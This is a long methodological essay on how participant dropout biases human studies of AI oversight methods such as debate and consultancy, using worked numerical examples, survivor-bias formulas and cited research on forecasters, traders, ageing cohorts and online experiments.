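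The late-2025 productivity experiment measured how long work took, and nobody in it had to decide whether an AI system's answer was correct. Being keen on AI is also different from being good at judging it. But an oversight study that compares judges with and without an AI assistant could easily lose the same sort of person from the unaided group. That group loses some of its more capable members if the people who refuse to work without AI are skilled at using it, but may lose some of its more gullible ones if they are merely trusting.

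A little evidence comes from *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), in which 32 people dropped out of a condition where an AI argued against a conspiracy theory. Three left a condition with an irrelevant AI conversation, and none left one that offered a list of information. This is strong evidence that the condition drove people out, and evidently talking to a chatbot was not the problem in itself. The evidence about who left is weak. Those who left reported slightly more trust in AI than those who stayed (p = 0.049), but one borderline result among several comparisons could easily be luck. The two groups did not reliably differ in demographics or in how conspiratorial their beliefs were beforehand.

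Dropout doesn't always differ between conditions. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off* (2026) followed participants for 28 days and found that the odds of dropping out were nearly the same across conditions (odds ratio 1.02, where 1 means no difference). But in the same analysis, an odds ratio of 2.10 between two waves of recruits was also indistinguishable from chance, so the study was evidently too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

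### Do better forecasters stay longer?

Forecasting tournaments are useful for testing whether skill is related to staying in a study. Participants make judgements for months, and researchers eventually score each judgement against what happened.

Few people dropped out within each year of the Good Judgment Project. Mellers and colleagues report 7% attrition in the first year and 3% in the second, and they attribute the lower rate to the fact that 86% of the second year's participants were returning and knew the task. Many more people left between the years. The first year began with 2,246 people and the second with 1,648. If 86% of the latter were returning, about 1,400 people came back and more than a third of the original group did not, although everyone had received an invitation and those who returned got a $100 bonus. Comparing the two years' scores would therefore mean comparing rather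 different groups, despite the low attrition within each year.

Among forecasters who worked in teams, those who posted more comments tended to be more accurate. The correlation was about 0.2 in each year, which accounts for only 4% or 5% of the variation in accuracy. Commenting is also different from staying in the study, and exchanging information may itself have improved people's forecasts.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts combined from many people. Dropping those who had taken part very little generally made the combined forecast more accurate. The paper suggests that accurate forecasters are probably more active, and that people who contribute only a few forecasts add noise. Only the first explanation would link skill to persistence, and practice could partly explain that link.

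Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate in *Forecasting Tournaments* that recruiting and retaining better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the advantage their forecasters had over those in rival research programmes. The estimate does not separate recruitment from retention, so retention alone presumably accounts for less than the full 10%.

Scientific careers show a clearer link between ability and staying. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) tracked researchers who published at two leading machine-learning conferences and found that those who disappeared after 2013 were disproportionately junior, with fewer papers and less influence. But conference reviewers reject papers, so some of these researchers did not choose to leave. The losses therefore combine attrition with screening, as they would in a long oversight study that dismisses judges for poor work.

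This evidence modestly supports the usual assumption that stronger participants stay, at least in work they find interesting. Few forecasters can have stayed for the money, which was $150 for most of a year. People who enjoy a task enough to do it for so little are likely to be better at it than average. This reasoning may not apply to paid judges reading their fortieth debate about a short story.

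### When to expect each direction

Weak judges are most likely to leave when participants vary widely in ability at the start, learn how they are doing and are paid by results. Weak judges may also leave volunteer projects, because interest and skill tend to go together. Skill should affect dropout less in a pool like Parrish's main group or Khan's 21 judges, because the researchers had already removed the people most likely to do badly.

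Strong judges are more likely to leave when pay is flat and low, careful work takes much longer than careless work, and the study runs long enough for them to get better offers. Screening judges at the start does not protect against this and may make it worse, because it selects people whom other employers also want.

How much judges dislike a condition depends on what it asks of them, and those who stay may stand out for their patience or enthusiasm for AI rather than their skill at judging. Either trait could raise or lower accuracy, depending on the task. A ban on AI is likely to put off more people each year as they get used to working with it.

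The timing of a departure can suggest its cause. A judge who leaves the day after seeing a bad score may be reacting to it, which can't be true of someone who leaves during the instructions. Judges in the same study can also leave for different reasons at different times. Impatient judges might leave in the first week, discouraged ones in the second and the best-qualified in the fifth. The average skill of the remaining judges could then rise early and fall later, even if no judge's skill changed.

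## How can dropout raise accuracy and look like learning?

In a new hypothetical group of 40 judges, 20 are right 60% of the time, 20 are right 80% of the time, and nobody's accuracy changes. The weaker judges find the work more discouraging, so 80% of them return from one session to the next, compared with 95% of the stronger ones.

| Session | Weaker judges present | Stronger judges present | Total | Average accuracy |
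|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 16 | 19 | 35 | 70.9% |
| 3 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 30.9 | 71.7% |
| 4 | 10.2 | 17.1 | 27.4 | 72.5% |
| 5 | 8.2 | 16.3 | 24.5 | 73.3% |
| 6 | 6.6 | 15.5 | 22.0 | 74.1% |

The fractions are averages over many imaginary runs of the study. By session six about 22 judges remain, and their average accuracy is four points above the group's starting average. On a graph this would look like steady learning. If the study ran long enough, the average would level off near 80%, once almost all the weaker judges had dropped out. Real learning often levels off too, so the shape of the curve doesn't help distinguish learning from dropout.

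In a study this small, the rise could easily go unnoticed. With eight questions per session, the 40 judges give 320 verdicts in session one, and the judges who remain give about 176 in session six. Luck in those answers alone gives the difference between the two averages a standard error of about four points, as large as the rise. With 4,000 judges, the rise would still be four points but the standard error would be less than half a point, so it would be easier to mistake the effect of dropout for learning.

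### The size of the survivor bias

A short formula gives the exact size of the effect. Let A be a judge's accuracy, and let S be 1 if the judge is still present at the session in question and 0 if not. The average accuracy of the survivors is

E[A | stayed] = E[A × S] / Pr(stayed)

Here E means an average over all the judges who started. Multiplying by S removes the leavers from the total, and dividing by the share who stayed turns what is left into an average over survivors. The covariance of accuracy and staying is, by definition,

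Cov(A, stayed) = E[A × S] − E[A] × Pr(stayed)

Dividing this by Pr(stayed) and using the first equation gives

E[A | stayed] − E[A] = Cov(A, stayed) / Pr(stayed)

The left-hand side is the survivor bias, the average accuracy of those who stayed minus the average accuracy of everyone who started. The covariance measures how accuracy and staying vary together. It is zero if good and bad judges are equally likely to stay, positive if better judges are more likely to stay, and negative if better judges tend to leave for better work. Pr(stayed) is the share of judges who stayed. Because it is in the denominator, the same covariance produces a larger bias when fewer people remain.

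In the example, 77.4% of the stronger judges and 32.8% of the weaker ones reach session six, which is 55.1% overall. The stronger judges are 10 points above the starting average and the weaker ones 10 points below it, so

Cov = ½ × 10 × (0.774 − 0.551) + ½ × (−10) × (0.328 − 0.551) = 2.23 points

Dividing 2.23 by 0.551 gives 4.05 points, the rise in the table.

Researchers with real data may find another version of the formula easier to use:

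survivor bias = share who left × (average of stayers − average of leavers)

Survivor bias at the start of a study can be calculated using only people's starting scores. *Verbal fluency after cochlear implantation* (2026) reports these scores for a group from a long-running English study of ageing, who took a test scored by the number of words they could produce. Only 100 people, or 26.1% of the group, were still taking part at the last follow-up. They averaged 21.6 words at the start, compared with 16.3 for those who later left. The survivor bias is the share who left multiplied by the difference in starting scores, 0.739 × 5.3, or 3.9 words. The whole group therefore averaged about 17.7 words at the start, so treating the survivors as typical would overestimate the group's average starting score by more than a fifth.

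Heavy losses don't always have this effect. In the same paper, only 28 of 74 people with cochlear implants remained at the end, but their starting scores didn't differ significantly from those of the people who left. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a modest difference.

Because a correlation can't be greater than 1, the formula also limits the survivor bias to the standard deviation of accuracy multiplied by the square root of (share who left / share who stayed). In the example, the standard deviation is 10 points, so if 5% of the judges left, the bias could be at most 2.3 points, even if they were the worst judges. With 45% gone, as at session six, the limit is about 9 points, and the actual bias is a little under half of that.

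Selection can continue for years, with weaker participants still dropping out at a higher rate after the first departures. *Cohort Profile Update* describes two groups of people, born in 1921 and 1936, whom researchers have tested repeatedly in old age. In both groups, the people who dropped out after each of the first three rounds had lower IQ scores than those who carried on. Illness and frailty presumably explain much of this, and they matter less in a six-week study of paid judges.

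### Separating learning from a change of membership

If nobody joins partway through, any change in the group's average between two sessions has two parts:

change in average = average change among judges present at both sessions + (earlier average of those who returned − earlier average of everyone present then)

The first part is change within judges, which includes learning, and the second is change in who is present. In the example, the 22 survivors don't improve, so the first part is zero. They already averaged 74.1% in session one, against 70% for the whole group, and that difference accounts for the whole rise.

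Now suppose every judge also improves by one point per session, and the same people leave as before. The average then rises from 70% to 79.1%. A reader of the graph would think the judges had improved by about nine points through learning, when each had improved by five.

A team can do this calculation with three averages: everyone's in session one, and those of the participants who stayed in sessions one and six. If replacements join partway, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the team also has to work out how much they shift the average.

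### Four ways to draw a learning curve

The simplest of several ways to estimate how much judges improve is the raw curve, which plots the average accuracy of whoever is present at each session. It reflects both learning and any change in who attends.

A completers-only curve leaves out everyone who missed the end of the study, so every point comes from the same people. In the example, the curve is flat at 74.1%, which correctly shows that nobody learned. But it gives the wrong accuracy for the 40 people who started, and it discards the work of about 18 judges.

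Carhart (1997), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, measured the same error in level among investment funds. Commercial databases often listed only the funds still operating, so their averages were completers-only averages. Carhart used records that also included closed funds and found that survivors-only data overstated average returns by 0.43 percentage points a year in five-year samples and by about one point a year in samples longer than fifteen years. The error grew because closed funds had usually done badly for several years, and a longer sample leaves out more of them.

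A third approach keeps everyone's data but gives each judge a separate starting level, called an intercept, and estimates one rate of improvement for the whole group:

accuracy of judge i at session t = starting level of judge i + shared slope × (t − 1) + chance

A model that gives each judge a separate starting level compares judges only with their own earlier work, so permanent differences in skill can't look like improvement. Judges who left after session three still contribute their results from sessions one to three. A common variant treats the starting levels as random draws from a bell curve. This pulls the estimates for judges with little data towards the group average, so the change in who remains still slightly affects the estimated improvement per session.

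The fourth approach gives each judge a slope as well as a starting level, then averages the slopes. This allows for some judges learning faster than others.

In the 40-judge example, any of the last three methods gives the correct answer of no improvement, because the judges who leave differ from the others only in their skill level, which never changes.

### When slow learners leave first

The methods do less well if judges leave because they aren't improving. In a modified version of the example, all 40 judges start at 70%, but 20 gain two points per session and the other 20 gain nothing. As before, 95% of the first group and 80% of the second return each time. If everyone had stayed, the average would have risen by five points by session six.

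| Method | Estimated gain when weaker judges leave and nobody learns | Estimated gain when slow learners leave |
|---|---|---|
| Raw curve | 4.1 points | 7.0 points |
| Completers only | 0 | 7.0 |
| Separate starting levels, shared slope | 0 | 6.6 |
| Separate starting levels and slopes, each judge counted equally | 0 | 5.4 |
| True average gain for all 40 | 0 | 5.0 |

When all judges start at the same accuracy but slower learners drop out more often, analyzing only completers removes none of the error. Completers differ from dropouts only in how fast they learn, so there is no difference in starting accuracy to remove. Fitting one shared slope to all judges is barely better, because a judge with six sessions provides far more information about the slope than a judge with two, and most judges with six sessions are fast learners.

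Averaging the judges' individual slopes comes closest to the true gain but still overstates it. One in five judges in the slow group leaves after a single session, which is too few to calculate a slope. The average therefore includes about 19 fast learners and 16 slow ones.

The figure of 5.4 is also hard to reach in practice. If a judge answers eight questions in each of two sessions and then quits, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 23 points per session, when the true slope is zero or two. Weighting each slope by its precision is a sensible way to handle this noise, but it raises the estimate back to 6.6, because the people who stayed have the more precise slopes.

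Projecting a leaver's slope into sessions the leaver never attended has another problem. A judge who made no progress in two sessions might have caught on in the fourth. Another might have stopped trying after deciding to leave, in which case the decision caused the flat scores rather than the reverse. *A joint analysis of dropout and learning functions in human decision-making*, which covers more than 1.2 million players of a harder version of tic-tac-toe, argues that researchers need to study what drives dropout together with learning when people can quit as they please. That seems right, but even a joint model has to assume something about how leavers would have done, and more data from the people who stayed can't test that assumption.

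### Lucky scores can hide learning

Selection can also make real improvement look like decline, through regression to the mean. People picked for an extreme score tend to score closer to average next time because the first score was partly luck.

Suppose a team gives a large pool of applicants 24 pilot questions each and keeps the top half. True accuracy across the whole pool averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 5 points (a variance of 25). Luck adds a variance of about 75 × 25 / 24, or 78, so pilot scores have a variance of 103 and a standard deviation of about 10 points, twice the spread in true accuracy.

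In a bell-shaped distribution, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen judges score about 8 points above average in the pilot. The share of this lead that comes from skill is

skill variance / (skill variance + luck variance) = 25 / 103, or about 24%

So only about 2 of the 8 points should persist. The chosen judges score 83% in the pilot and about 77% on the next set of equally hard questions, even though they haven't become any worse at judging.

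If these judges then improve by four points through practice, they will score 81%. A graph that starts with the pilot would show a two-point fall, and the team might conclude that its training had failed or that the judges were tired. The rejected half scored about 67% in the pilot and would score about 73% on a second test, so a remedial course for them would appear to work even if it taught them nothing.

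The simplest remedy is to leave the selection scores off the graph and start it with scores on new questions, as Parrish and Khan did. A longer pilot also helps, but the team would need to ask each applicant about 75 questions before even half of the chosen judges' lead was likely to persist.

### Quitting after a bad day

Luck also affects which judges drop out. Suppose every judge has a true accuracy of exactly 75% and quits after any session with four or fewer right answers out of eight. About 11% of the remaining judges leave after each session, all because of bad luck. The raw accuracy curve correctly stays flat at 75%.

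The completers-only curve is wrong in this case. Judges reach session six only if they avoid a bad score in each of the first five sessions, so the completers average 78.7% in those sessions. Their average in session six is 75%, because those who score badly in that session are still counted. This makes the judges' accuracy appear to drop at the end.

The two-part calculation also goes wrong. Between any two sessions, it shows a 3.7-point gain in accuracy from the change in membership and a 3.7-point decline among the remaining judges, but neither happened. The calculation is correct for the recorded scores, but it counts the survivors' good luck as skill. A team can guard against this by measuring the survivors' head start on questions that did not affect whether they stayed, such as an entry test whose results the judges never saw.

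Averaging the judges' individual accuracy scores makes the group look less accurate than it is. If someone quits after one terrible session, their score stays at 46% because they have no later sessions to offset the bad luck. Over six sessions, the average of these individual scores is 71%, four points below every judge's true accuracy. The economist Linnainmaa describes the same effect in mutual funds. Funds tend to disappear after poor results, so estimates of managers' skill are too low even in data that include every closed fund.

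Pooling all the verdicts would give the right answer here, 75%. In the original example, where judges differ in skill, pooling gives 71.8% instead of 70% because the stronger judges stay longer and answer more questions. A team that doesn't know whether its judges left because of poor skill or bad luck should report both averages. If the averages differ by several points, the reasons for leaving matter a good deal.

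### Practice or easier questions?

Judges may also do better in later sessions because the questions have become easier. If the questions in session six are four points easier than those in session one, all four kinds of learning curve will overstate the judges' improvement by four points. Harder questions, like those Khan's judges got in their second week, have the opposite effect.

The team can solve this by giving the questions to different judges in different random orders. A question that one judge meets in session one then reaches another in session six, and a model can estimate its difficulty separately:

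log-odds of a correct verdict = judge's skill + ease of the question + effect of sessions already completed

If everyone answers the questions in the same order, no statistical model can separate the effect of practice from differences in question difficulty, because each session always has the same questions. When people write the arguments, as in the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters also get practice, so dishonest debaters may be more skilful in the tenth week than in the first.

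Another solution is to recruit new judges late in the study and have them judge the same questions as the remaining original judges. Because both groups see the same questions, a gap between their scores can't come from the questions. It can come from practice, which the newcomers haven't had, or from selection. In the 40-judge example, newcomers recruited in the same way as the original group would score 70% in session six and the survivors 74.1%. The survivors had the same 4.1-point lead over the full original group in session one, and subtracting it leaves a practice effect of zero. A team that ignored dropout would wrongly attribute the gap to practice.

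Researchers on ageing have used this method for years because they have the opposite worry, that practice with the tests may hide an expected fall in scores. Elman, Buchholz and colleagues (2025), in *Practice effects persist over two decades of cognitive testing*, analysed 30 measures of mental ability in 1,608 American men, who were about 56 at the first round of testing and 74 at the fourth. The study recruited 193 new men of the same age as the others for the second round and 124 for the third.

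The study also had an unusually good measure of earlier ability, a test the men had taken when they joined the military at about age 20. The new men in the second round had done worse on it than the original group. The researchers put this down to chance in the sampling, but without an adjustment, the returning men's greater ability would have been mistaken for a practice effect.

After adjusting for age and early ability, Elman and colleagues found practice effects on 12 of the 30 measures at the second round, eight at the third and seven at the fourth. Most were between a seventh and a third of a standard deviation. Removing these effects raised the estimated share of men with mild cognitive impairment at the fourth round from 16.3% to 21.0%. So practice can affect scores even when people take a test only once every six years. Oversight judges return weekly, but they get new questions each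 time, and some of the benefit in the ageing study may have come from seeing the same material again.

*Age and cognitive decline in the UK Biobank*, which used data from a very large health study, similarly compared returning participants with people who had never taken the tests. It estimated that practice had raised scores by up to about 10% on one test and 18% on another.

A study that recruited no newcomers can sometimes use first-round scores from its own participants instead. *Practice Effects in Mild Cognitive Impairment Increase Reversion Rates and Delay Detection* describes a method that repeatedly picks a random quarter of the returning participants and matches them with other people from the first round on age, sex, education and estimated earlier IQ. The matched people's first scores stand in for those of newcomers. The pool of possible matches includes people who never came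 back, so it is more like the original sample than a pool of only returning participants would be.

Oversight researchers would need to adapt this, since judges normally see each question only once. If each judge got the questions in a random order, researchers could compare first-session verdicts on a question with verdicts that other judges with similar entry-test scores gave on it in later sessions.

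### How much of learning is really quitting?

The clearest evidence for this comes from share traders. Traders with more experience tend to do better, which could be because people learn by trading or because bad traders quit. In *Learning by Trading*, Seru, Shumway and Stoffman (2010) separated the two explanations by using nine years of individual investors' records to track how each investor performed and whether they were still trading.

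Some investors did improve with experience, while others found out they were bad at trading and stopped. Seru and colleagues attribute "a substantial part" of the overall learning to those who stopped, and conclude that earlier research significantly overestimated how fast investors improve because it ignored them. The investors who quit did learn about their own ability, but their departure raised average performance without making anyone a better trader.

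*Learning Fast or Slow* (Barber, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of how strong this effect can be. Each year 21 people take up trading, of whom one is skilled. The 20 unskilled traders lose a dollar each and quit after a year, while the skilled one earns a dollar a year for ten years. After a decade, 10 of the 30 people trading in any year are skilled, although only one newcomer in 21 is. Nobody learns to trade, but each year's intake goes from losing an average of 90 cents per person in its first year to making a dollar per remaining person in its second, because the unskilled traders have quit.

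Real traders' results only partly predict who quits. Barber and colleagues used every trade on the Taiwan Stock Exchange from 1992 to 2006 to study people who bought and sold the same share within a day. More than three-quarters of these day traders quit within two years, and those with poor results were more likely to quit. But past results made little difference among people with at least 50 days of experience. In the following twelve months, 96.4% of those who had made money traded again, as did 95.3% of those who had lost money.

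If judges in the 40-judge example came back at those rates, 96.4% of the stronger ones and 95.3% of the weaker ones each time, average accuracy would rise by only 0.3 points by session six, instead of four. Unlike day traders, oversight judges are paid for their time and don't lose their savings when they are wrong. But if they behave at all like traders, most of the false learning should appear in the early sessions, when people are still finding out whether they are good at the task.

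## Can dropout distort a comparison between two oversight methods?

If dropout raises the average accuracy of debate judges and consultancy judges by four points each, the difference between the two methods stays the same. A comparison goes wrong when dropout changes the two groups differently, which is the danger of differential attrition. The size of the error is a subtraction:

false gap = survivor bias in debate − survivor bias in consultancy

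Biases in the same direction partly cancel, while biases in opposite directions add up.

### What random assignment protects

Random assignment makes groups comparable because it doesn't depend on participants' characteristics. Wilson, Westgate and Aronson (2025), in *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online*, call it "the great equalizer", provided the sample is large enough. If judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the average true accuracy of two groups of 100 will typically differ by about 1.4 points, and that of two groups of 20 by about 3.2. These chance differences shrink as the study grows, and ordinary confidence intervals allow for them.

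When judges drop out, the makeup of each group depends partly on their choices as well as on random assignment. This can bias the comparison between the two methods. Confidence intervals don't account for that bias, and recruiting more judges doesn't reduce it.

### Two hundred judges and no true difference

In a hypothetical study, 100 judges use debate and 100 use consultancy. Each group has 50 strong judges, who are right 80% of the time, and 50 weak ones, who are right 60% of the time. The method does not affect any judge's accuracy.

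Suppose first that the dropout rates are unequal. Debate keeps 90% of both its strong and weak judges, while consultancy keeps 90% of its strong judges but only 50% of its weak ones. Now suppose that each method keeps 80 of its 100 judges, but debate loses 20 weak judges and consultancy loses 20 strong ones.

| | Strong judges remaining | Weak judges remaining | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
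| Either method at the start | 50 | 50 | 70.0% |
| Unequal dropout: debate | 45 | 45 | 70.0% |
| Unequal dropout: consultancy | 45 | 25 | 72.9% |
| Equal dropout: debate | 50 | 30 | 72.5% |
| Equal dropout: consultancy | 30 | 50 | 67.5% |

With unequal dropout, consultancy appears about three points better because half of its weak judges dropped out. With equal dropout, debate appears five points better, so the false gap is larger even though both methods lose the same number of judges. With 1,000 judges per method instead of 100, both gaps would stay the same size and would almost certainly be statistically significant.

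It helps to sort judges by what they would do under each method, as Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) do in *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*. Some would stay under either method, some only in debate, some only in consultancy, and some under neither. In the unequal example, if everyone who would tolerate consultancy would also tolerate debate, then 70 of every 100 judges would stay under either method, 20 weak ones would stay only in debate, and ten would stay under neither. Debate therefore keeps 90 judges, and without the 20 weak ones its average would also be 72.9% and the gap would vanish. Lee bounds, which put limits on the effect for people like the 70, rely on this kind of assumption about who stays.

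The example with equal dropout violates that assumption, because some judges would stay only in debate and others only in consultancy. This could easily happen if debate transcripts are too long for slow readers and consultancy bores people who read well. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, give a similar case from education. Struggling pupils may drop out of a state school that has no remedial maths programme. If the school introduces one, the parents of high achievers may move them to private schools because classes have grown. The school could lose the same number of pupils with or without the programme, even though different kinds of pupils would leave.

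Unequal dropout can also be harmless. If a faulty link locks out 30 consultancy judges regardless of skill, about 35 strong and 35 weak judges remain and the average is still 70%. Lo and colleagues similarly distinguish the content of a treatment from its delivery, using the example of a mailing experiment in which postage is applied carelessly to some of the letters. They add that such harmless losses are rare in their experience.

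### A fair comparison of only some of the judges

Dropout can leave a comparison fair and still make its result wrong for the people who started the study. Suppose debate raises weak judges' scores from 60% to 70% and leaves strong judges' scores at 80%. The true average effect across all 100 judges is five points. If each method keeps 45 strong judges and 25 weak ones, the remaining judges average 76.4% with debate and 72.9% with consultancy, a gap of 3.6 points.

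That gap is correct for the 70 people who remain in each group, since 25 of them gain ten points and 45 gain nothing. It is too small for the original 100 because the judges who left were mostly the ones debate would have helped. Either figure could be useful, depending on whether an organisation expects to lose the same kinds of people.

The false gaps in the earlier examples aren't true even of a narrower population, because no strong judge, weak judge or mixture of the two does three points better with consultancy. A biased comparison has to be corrected before anyone can generalise from it, and generalising from even a fair one requires an argument about who left. Lo and colleagues warn that an accurate estimate for people who would always stay can still be very misleading when dropout is heavy and the researchers want to know about everyone.

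### Eyeliner and gun control

The best-known demonstrations of differential attrition come from short online experiments. In *The pitfall of experimenting on the web*, Zhou and Fishbach (2016) ran four studies and deliberately ignored dropout in some of them to see what false conclusions would follow.

Study 1 used standard social psychology tasks, including ones meant to tire people's self-control or make them think more abstractly. Between 30% and 50% of participants quit during a single session, so high dropout isn't limited to studies that run for weeks.

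In Study 2, the researchers produced two results that can't be true. People who recalled a few happy events reported more effort than people who recalled many, probably because those who found it hard to think of many had already quit, though there could be other causes. In the other experiment, people who imagined applying eyeliner appeared to lose weight. The comparison group wrote about aftershave, and many people left once they saw the task, according to Collins's journalistic account of the research, *Thinking About Eyeliner Makes You Weigh Less*. Among those who remained, women made up 43% of the eyeliner group and 30% of the aftershave group, and the eyeliner group weighed about 23 pounds less.

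The share of women changed by 13 percentage points, which can't explain all of the 23-pound gap. For that change alone to produce the gap, men would have to outweigh women by about 177 pounds on average. The rest must have come from other differences among those who stayed, or from chance. Correcting only for gender would have removed a small part of the error.

Study 3 gave a plausible but false result. According to Collins, 198 people stated a position on gun control, half of them wrote an explanation of their position, and everyone was then asked for their position again. In the writing group 36% dropped out, compared with nobody in the other group. Most of those who left opposed gun control, so explaining one's views seemed to make people less favourable to gun rights. Suppose, for example, that 100 people are evenly divided on gun control and 36 leave, 27 of them opponents. The share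 of opponents then falls from 50% to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

Researchers can use the first round of answers to address this problem, either by comparing each remaining person's second answer with their first or by checking whether the remaining people in the two groups started with similar views. An oversight study can use an entry test in the same way.

In Study 4, Zhou and Fishbach tested what they call a partial remedy. They described the task, asked for participants' worker IDs and appealed to them not to spoil the research by quitting. According to Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, dropout fell from about 50% to about 20% in a five-minute survey. Ritchey and colleagues found no significant effect when they tried similar instructions in a half-hour study on Prolific.

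Many online experiments have little differential dropout. Prompted by Zhou and Fishbach's work, *Competition and moral behavior* checked for it in 45 experimental designs that all addressed the same question. Average dropout was 7.9% in the competition condition and 8.6% in the control condition, not a significant difference. But two of the 45 designs did show a difference at p < 0.005, when only about 0.2 would be expected by chance. The risk seems to depend on what participants have to do in a particular task.

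### When the careful people leave

In the unequal example, the more discouraging method kept the better judges. The opposite happened in *Data Replicada #6* (Joe and Leif, 2020), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. Joe and Leif repeated an experiment in which people wrote about either three times when resources were scarce or three things they had done the previous week. The participants then guessed the quality of ten computer monitors from their prices alone. As in the original experiment, the link between price and guessed quality was weaker in the scarcity group.

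But far more people had quit the scarcity task. One researcher read all the written answers and found that 23.4% of the scarcity group had ignored the instructions, compared with 11.1% of the other group. Joe and Leif suggest that honest participants couldn't think of three examples and left, while people who only wanted the money typed anything and stayed. Careless people also rated the monitors more or less at random, which weakened the link between ratings and price. There was no sign of the effect among people who had followed the instructions.

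The original experimenters replied that the share of poor answers in their data did not differ between the groups (p = 0.50), and that a person who had never been short of anything might find scarcity hard to fake. In a later run by Joe and Leif with 1,556 people, the scarcity task again lost more participants, but one of the false effects did not return, which suggests that differential attrition can bias a comparison but doesn't always do so.

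The same mechanism could affect oversight studies. Checking every quotation in a debate properly is hard, and judges can easily skip it. If 23.4% of the remaining debate judges and 11.1% of the remaining consultancy judges were guessing, and the rest were right 80% of the time, debate would score 73.0% and consultancy 76.7%. A reader would conclude that debate was almost four points worse, when the gap arose only because debate had lost more of the judges who took the work seriously.

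Joe and Leif also tried to prevent the problem through study design. In a study of 2,101 people, they warned a randomly chosen half about a tedious vowel-counting task, asked whether they wanted to continue, and made them do it before the writing began. This greatly reduced dropout, but the scarcity group still lost many more people than the other group. Lowering the dropout rate therefore doesn't prove that the groups are comparable.

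### Counting who left, and comparing who stayed

Researchers usually look for this bias by comparing dropout rates between conditions (a dropout-rate test) or by checking whether people in the different conditions still resemble each other on traits recorded before the experiment (a baseline test). Ghanem and colleagues reviewed 96 field experiments in economics, of which 77 were missing data on a relevant outcome for at least 1% of participants. Of these 77, 79% reported a dropout-rate test and 61% a baseline test.

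A test comparing dropout rates detects the unequal dropout in the invented study, where debate loses ten judges and consultancy loses 30, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand studies. In the version with equal dropout, the test finds no difference, even though that version has the false five-point gap. If a faulty link had locked out 30 consultancy judges at random, the test would have flagged a fair comparison. Ghanem and colleagues conclude that equal dropout rates are neither necessary for a valid comparison nor, without further assumptions, sufficient.

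A baseline test compares the judges who remain in each condition, which is closer to the real problem. Suppose the team knows which judges are strong. With equal dropout, strong judges make up 62.5% of those remaining in debate and 37.5% in consultancy, and the test easily detects the difference (p = 0.002). With unequal dropout, the shares are 50% and 64%, and the p-value is 0.07, which many papers would report as no significant difference.

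In 68% of the experiments that had a baseline test, researchers looked only at the people who stayed. Ghanem and colleagues recommend comparing the leavers as well, in the same test. In the unequal example, half of the debate leavers are strong but only a sixth of the consultancy leavers are, and a joint test of stayers and leavers gives a p-value of about 0.02. This requires no extra data collection, because the team already has entry scores for everyone it assigned.

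Entry tests measure skill imperfectly. With only a twelve-question entry test, the team would detect the imbalance in the equal-dropout example about half the time. Testing more traits doesn't necessarily help. In the review by Ghanem and colleagues, 76% of the experiments with a baseline test checked an average of 17 variables one at a time, with no correction for the number of tests. If the variables were unrelated, at least one would look unbalanced by chance in 58% of sound studies.

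Ghanem and colleagues also separate a test for a fair comparison among those who remain from a stricter test for everyone assigned. They illustrate both with Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave poor households cash if their children attended school and the family visited health centres. About 18% of children and 16% of adults were missing at follow-up. The outcomes recorded before the programme were:

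| Before the programme | Programme, stayed | Control, stayed | Programme, left | Control, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children in school | 87.8% | 87.4% | 61.5% | 60.5% |
| Adults in paid work | 46.3% | 46.8% | 47.2% | 48.6% |

For schooling, the programme and control groups match among stayers and among leavers, so the measured gain of 4.6 percentage points looks like a fair estimate for the children who stayed. But the children who left had been much less likely to be in school, so the estimate may not hold for all children. For paid work, stayers and leavers are similar in both groups, and there is no sign in the data that dropout biased the estimate for stayers or for all children. Attrition can therefore be a problem for one outcome and not for another in the same experiment. In an oversight study, judges who leave might be no less accurate than the rest but much slower, so dropout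 would distort a comparison of speed more than one of accuracy.

Ghanem and colleagues applied their tests to four published experiments with heavy dropout. About two-thirds of the outcomes passed both tests, and the others failed only the stricter one. That is mildly reassuring about comparisons between conditions, though the experiments tested economic programmes, and none required weeks of difficult reading.

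### What a passed test is worth

Researchers can easily read too much into tests that compare dropout rates and baseline characteristics. *Maybe I Will Just Send a Quick Text…*, a study of distracted drivers, lost 198 people between two rounds. Leavers and stayers did not differ significantly at baseline, and dropout rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions (p = 0.458). The researchers concluded that the data were missing at random and that further tests were unwarranted. But missing at random means that, given the recorded data, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on its value, and nobody can check that without the missing values. For example, a driver who left because the programme had failed to change a bad habit could have looked similar at baseline to drivers who stayed.

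Small studies pass these tests easily. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off*, where dropout hardly differed between conditions, followed only 31 people in its four-week experiment on motivating exercise. If 31 people were divided into groups of 15 and 16 and the smaller group lost nobody, the larger group would have to lose at least five people, nearly a third of its members, for the difference to be significant on a standard exact test.

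The tests matter less when very few people leave. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 Americans to see identical information presented as AI-generated or as ordinary search results, and 2.62% dropped out overall. Suppose an oversight study lost that share of judges from both debate and consultancy. If the judges who left debate were ten percentage points less accurate than those who stayed, and the judges who left consultancy were ten points more accurate than those who stayed, dropout would create a false gap of 0.0262 × 10 + 0.0262 × 10, or about half a point.

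A low overall dropout rate can still hide a high rate in one group. Li and Aral also tested several designs for AI answers, such as adding references or highlighting uncertain passages. In an experiment with six groups of equal size, an overall rate of 2.62% could mean that one group lost almost 16% of its members while the others lost none. Readers therefore need the dropout rate for each group being compared.

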